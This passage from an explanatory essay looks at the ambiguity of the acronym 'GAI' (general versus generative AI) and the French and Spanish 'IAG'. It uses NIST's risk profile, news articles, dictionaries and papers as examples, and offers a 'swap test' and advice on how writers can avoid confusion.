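He could also distinguish the two ideas more sharply than a writer can now, since he described AGI as "still only theoretical". Some researchers now argue that the leading language models are already general. It is a mistake to assume that generative AI and AGI are the same without noticing that the claim needs an argument, but someone who has considered the researchers' argument and accepts it is not confused.

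### Reading the acronym wrongly

Few cases of someone expanding "GAI" wrongly are documented. The clearest is the forum commenter who took it to mean "Global AI", which is neither of the usual meanings. Two later examples look like mix-ups between general and generative AI, but the errors are in the texts themselves and don't show that any reader was misled.

*Views about ChatGPT* (2024) defines "GAI" as "generative artificial intelligence". Then, in a sentence about the quality of "GAI writing", it describes a study that compared abstracts by humans with abstracts by "artificial general intelligence". The latter presumably came from a chatbot. Somebody may have expanded the acronym incorrectly, though the phrase could also have come from the earlier study. The French-language trade publication ActuIA has a topic page that defines "IAG" as general AI, but the only story linked there, from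 April 2025, is about generative AI.

Two apparent slips do not show whether the mistake is common or rare, because people who misread an acronym without noticing leave no record of doing so.

### When a misreading goes unnoticed

A wrong expansion of "GAI" is hardest to notice when the sentence still makes sense with it, because nothing prompts the reader to question it. One way to check for this is to replace "GAI" with "general AI", then with "generative AI", and see whether both versions are believable. If one is absurd, the reader will probably stop and look for a definition.

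The Next Web's *The US Air Force is working on general artificial intelligence* (2018) is about a paper by Paul Yaworsky, a scientist at the Air Force's research laboratory, that proposes a hierarchical model of how intelligence works. The article defines GAI as AI "with human-level or better cognition". Someone compiling a list of military AI projects might shorten the headline to "The US Air Force is working on GAI". A policy reader in 2026 could easily take this to mean generative AI, since any large organisation might want software that drafts and summarises documents. The reader would then wrongly conclude that the Air Force was developing text or image generators four years before ChatGPT, and might look for the contracts and the rules on their use.

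The rest of the article would correct the mistake. The Next Web reported that there was "no accepted or understood route to GAI", which was untrue of generative AI in 2018. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Storey, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives generative adversarial networks, from 2014, as an early example of generative AI. The journalist seems to have chosen the abbreviation, because Yaworsky wrote "general AI" and "AGI" in the passages the article quotes.

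The first sentence of the weapons entry in NIST's profile also passes the swap test. In the future, NIST writes, "GAI may enable malicious actors to more easily access CBRN weapons". If "GAI" is read as "general AI", this becomes a familiar warning about a powerful machine that nobody has built. A policy reader would wrongly conclude that a US standards agency was forecasting human-level AI, and that the danger needed no attention until such a system arrived. The reader might then leave existing chatbots out of a plan for weapons risks, although NIST wanted continuing assessments of what current AI tools could do. The phrase "existing GAI tools" at the end of the entry corrects the misreading, because few people in July 2024 thought that human-level general AI already existed.

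Sentences about dangerous capabilities often make sense under either meaning of "GAI", because a human-level AI could presumably help with the same things as a versatile language model. NIST's sentence about GAI making cyberattacks easier is an example.

The profile's appendix on content provenance, the origin and history of a piece of content, is much harder to misread. NIST writes there that provenance records can include information about the "creators of GAI content", and discusses watermarks that help identify where a file came from. The passage makes sense only if "GAI" means generative AI. If it meant general AI, the records would cover content made with a human-level system but leave out deepfakes from an ordinary image generator, and there would be no reason to exclude those.

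The result of a swap test depends partly on what the reader believes. Someone who thinks leading language models are already general AI will accept more of the swapped sentences, including the one about "existing GAI tools". But for that reader the two expansions often refer to the same products, so a wrong guess does less harm.

### How the acronym loses its expansion

NIST explained what it meant by "GAI" on the first page of its profile, and The Next Web explained the term in its opening lines. People who read either text from the beginning are unlikely to misunderstand it, but the explanations don't help people who see only a fragment.

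Some of the fragments come from NIST's own catalogue page, which lists the keywords "GAI" and "GAI Risk" separately from "Generative AI", with nothing to link them. The title makes the meaning clear on that page, but a database that sorts publications by keyword could show "GAI Risk" alone. Search results can also omit the context. The weapons entry is on page 5, four pages after the definition, and a search engine might show its first sentence without the footnote. The headings don't help much, since one of the main sections is titled "Suggested Actions to Manage GAI Risks".

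When other people retitle a document, they can remove the expansion of "GAI". An online law casebook reprints the profile under the heading "NIST GAI Framework (Abridged)". The heading omits "generative" and changes "Profile" to "Framework", which also blurs the difference between this document and the broader framework it accompanies. Students who open the chapter will find the original title just below the heading and the definition, which NIST put in a footnote, in the main text. But a syllabus or a citation may contain only the heading.

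NIST is hardly to blame for that heading, which it didn't write. But it chose the keywords and section titles, and could easily have written "generative AI" in them.

A reader who looks up the acronym may find only one of the two meanings. Merriam-Webster's entry for *GAI* gives only generative AI and dates the first known use to 2021. Wikipedia's list of meanings for "GAI" includes generative AI, an airport in Maryland and the chemical compound gallium monoiodide, but not general AI. Either would help someone who had seen the acronym in NIST's profile, but would mislead a reader of the 2018 article, where it means general AI.

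This could matter in court. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* explains that courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their widely shared "ordinary meaning", which may differ from how experts use them. If a regulation used "GAI" without defining it, a court might settle on the dictionary's meaning even if the drafters meant general AI.

### Governable AI and the French and Spanish "IAG"

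Sometimes "GAI" means neither general nor generative AI, even in a paper about AI. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, use it for a safety framework in which a separate module checks an AI's commands against fixed rules before they reach, for example, a car's brakes. They also discuss AGI, superintelligence and large language models, so the context is little help to a reader who has missed the definition. They write that they "validate GAI's security through both empirical and formal methods". This claim is only about the framework, but a reader who took "GAI" to mean general AI would think human-level AI had been shown to be secure, and one who took it to mean generative AI would think the same of chatbots.

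The ambiguity is worse in French and Spanish. English writers can use AGI for general AI, but in French, *intelligence artificielle générale* and *intelligence artificielle générative* are both abbreviated IAG, as are the corresponding Spanish terms.

Official Spanish-language documents from 2025 use "IAG" for both meanings. UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), a May report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, uses it for systems that can equal or surpass human intelligence in various cognitive tasks. In September a Mexican university's council approved UQROO's *Protocolo para el uso ético y responsable de la Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2025), in which "IAG" means generative AI.

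In French, ActuIA defines "IAG" as general AI, but Gouvernement du Québec's *Mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) uses it for generative AI. This directive, dated 5 December, requires public bodies to base any use of an IAG system on a risk-management process. The rule would be just as sensible for human-level AI, so it passes the swap test. A translator who turned "IAG" into "AGI" would make Quebec appear to have regulated human-level AI in its public offices. The directive's examples of publicly available IAG systems are Copilot and ChatGPT.

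The directive takes its definition from Quebec's language office, the OQLF. In its entry for *intelligence artificielle générative*, the office warns that "IAG" can also mean general AI, and in its entry for *intelligence artificielle générale*, it warns that "IAG" can also mean generative AI. Both entries add that people sometimes write "IAg" to distinguish the two concepts, but neither specifies which concept gets the small *g*. The office lists "GAI" as an English equivalent only for the generative term.

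### How to work out what "GAI" means

A reader who meets an unexplained "GAI" can first look for the full words in the original document's title, opening pages, footnotes and list of abbreviations. If they aren't there, or only an excerpt is available, the date, the type of text and the neighbouring words can help.

| Clue | Suggests general AI | Suggests generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Before 2021 | 2024 or later |
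| Type of text | A forum on AI risk, an article about the future of AI, a translation from Chinese | A risk-management guide, advice for lawyers, a study of teaching |
| Neighbouring words | "narrow", "human-level", "superintelligence" | "prompts", "synthetic content", "watermark" |

The date is most useful for older texts. A "GAI" from 2009 or 2018 probably means general AI, though someone may yet find a text from before 2021 that uses it for generative AI. In 2023 writers used both meanings. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used "GAI" for generative AI in April, and Coyne used it for general AI in May.

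A contrast between GAI and AGI is another good clue, because writers who draw it are unlikely to mean general AI by both. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call an upgraded ChatGPT a small step for "generative AI (GAI)" but a giant leap for "artificial general intelligence (AGI)". Finding both abbreviations in the same text is weaker evidence, since Coyne used both for general AI. A mention of ChatGPT proves little for the same reason.

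If the clues conflict, a reader can try the swap test on nearby sentences until one makes sense with only one expansion. If neither expansion works anywhere, the acronym may stand for something else, such as "Governable AI". If both work everywhere, it is better to quote "GAI" unexpanded and say that its meaning is unclear than to guess.

*Artificial muses*, a paper on creativity from March 2023, is a hard case. It mentions the "growing potential for GAI to perform complex tasks", and a reader who saw only that phrase could expand the abbreviation either way. The date doesn't settle the meaning, and the fact that this is an academic paper on creativity is only weak evidence for generative AI. The introduction begins with machines that beat people at chess and Go, and describes GAI as an approach that lets machines learn and "adapt to new situations". These details, along with "human-level"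 in the title, suggest general AI, but the same pages mention written prompts, ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, which suggest generative AI.

Here, "human-level" describes creativity, which is one ability, rather than everything people can do. Another sentence describes GAI as producing large amounts of new text and images from prompts by combining existing data. That fits generative AI well but would be a strangely limited description of a machine that matches people at almost everything. "GAI" in this paper therefore means generative AI, and the full title confirms this by referring to "Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots".

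### What writers can do

Writers can spare readers most of this work by using "AGI" and "GenAI", which are hard to confuse even in a fragment. Storey and colleagues discuss both ideas in one paper and write "GenAI" for generative AI. Their heading "Evolution from General AI to Generative AI" would have read "Evolution from GAI to GAI" if they had abbreviated both terms as "GAI".

The OQLF recommends giving the full words first, with the abbreviation in brackets, which makes the meaning clear to people who start at the beginning. For everyone else, writers also need the full words in titles, headings, keywords and any sentence that others are likely to quote. This makes the text longer, and Kaiser, who wants journalists to write "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence" instead of "AI", concedes that the longer terms are unwieldy and might get fewer clicks. A small letter, as in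 "IAg", takes no extra space, but it can't be heard, disappears in a heading set in capitals, and helps only readers who already know the convention.

Spelling out an abbreviation doesn't prevent confusion when readers may attach a different meaning to the full phrase. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) avoids the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and other legislation already used it. The paper instead uses "frontier AI", which it describes as a narrower class of relatively advanced systems with general-purpose abilities. Similar reasoning now counts against using "GAI" for general AI, since NIST's profile and a major dictionary both define the acronym as generative AI.

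Rules and contracts need to define "GAI" as well as spell it out. The Institute for Law & AI describes "narrowing definitions", which exclude things a term might otherwise cover. NIST's footnote, for example, excludes generative systems that are not foundation models. If a company copied NIST's recommendations into its own policy and correctly expanded "GAI" to "generative AI" but left out the footnote, its policy would cover those systems too.
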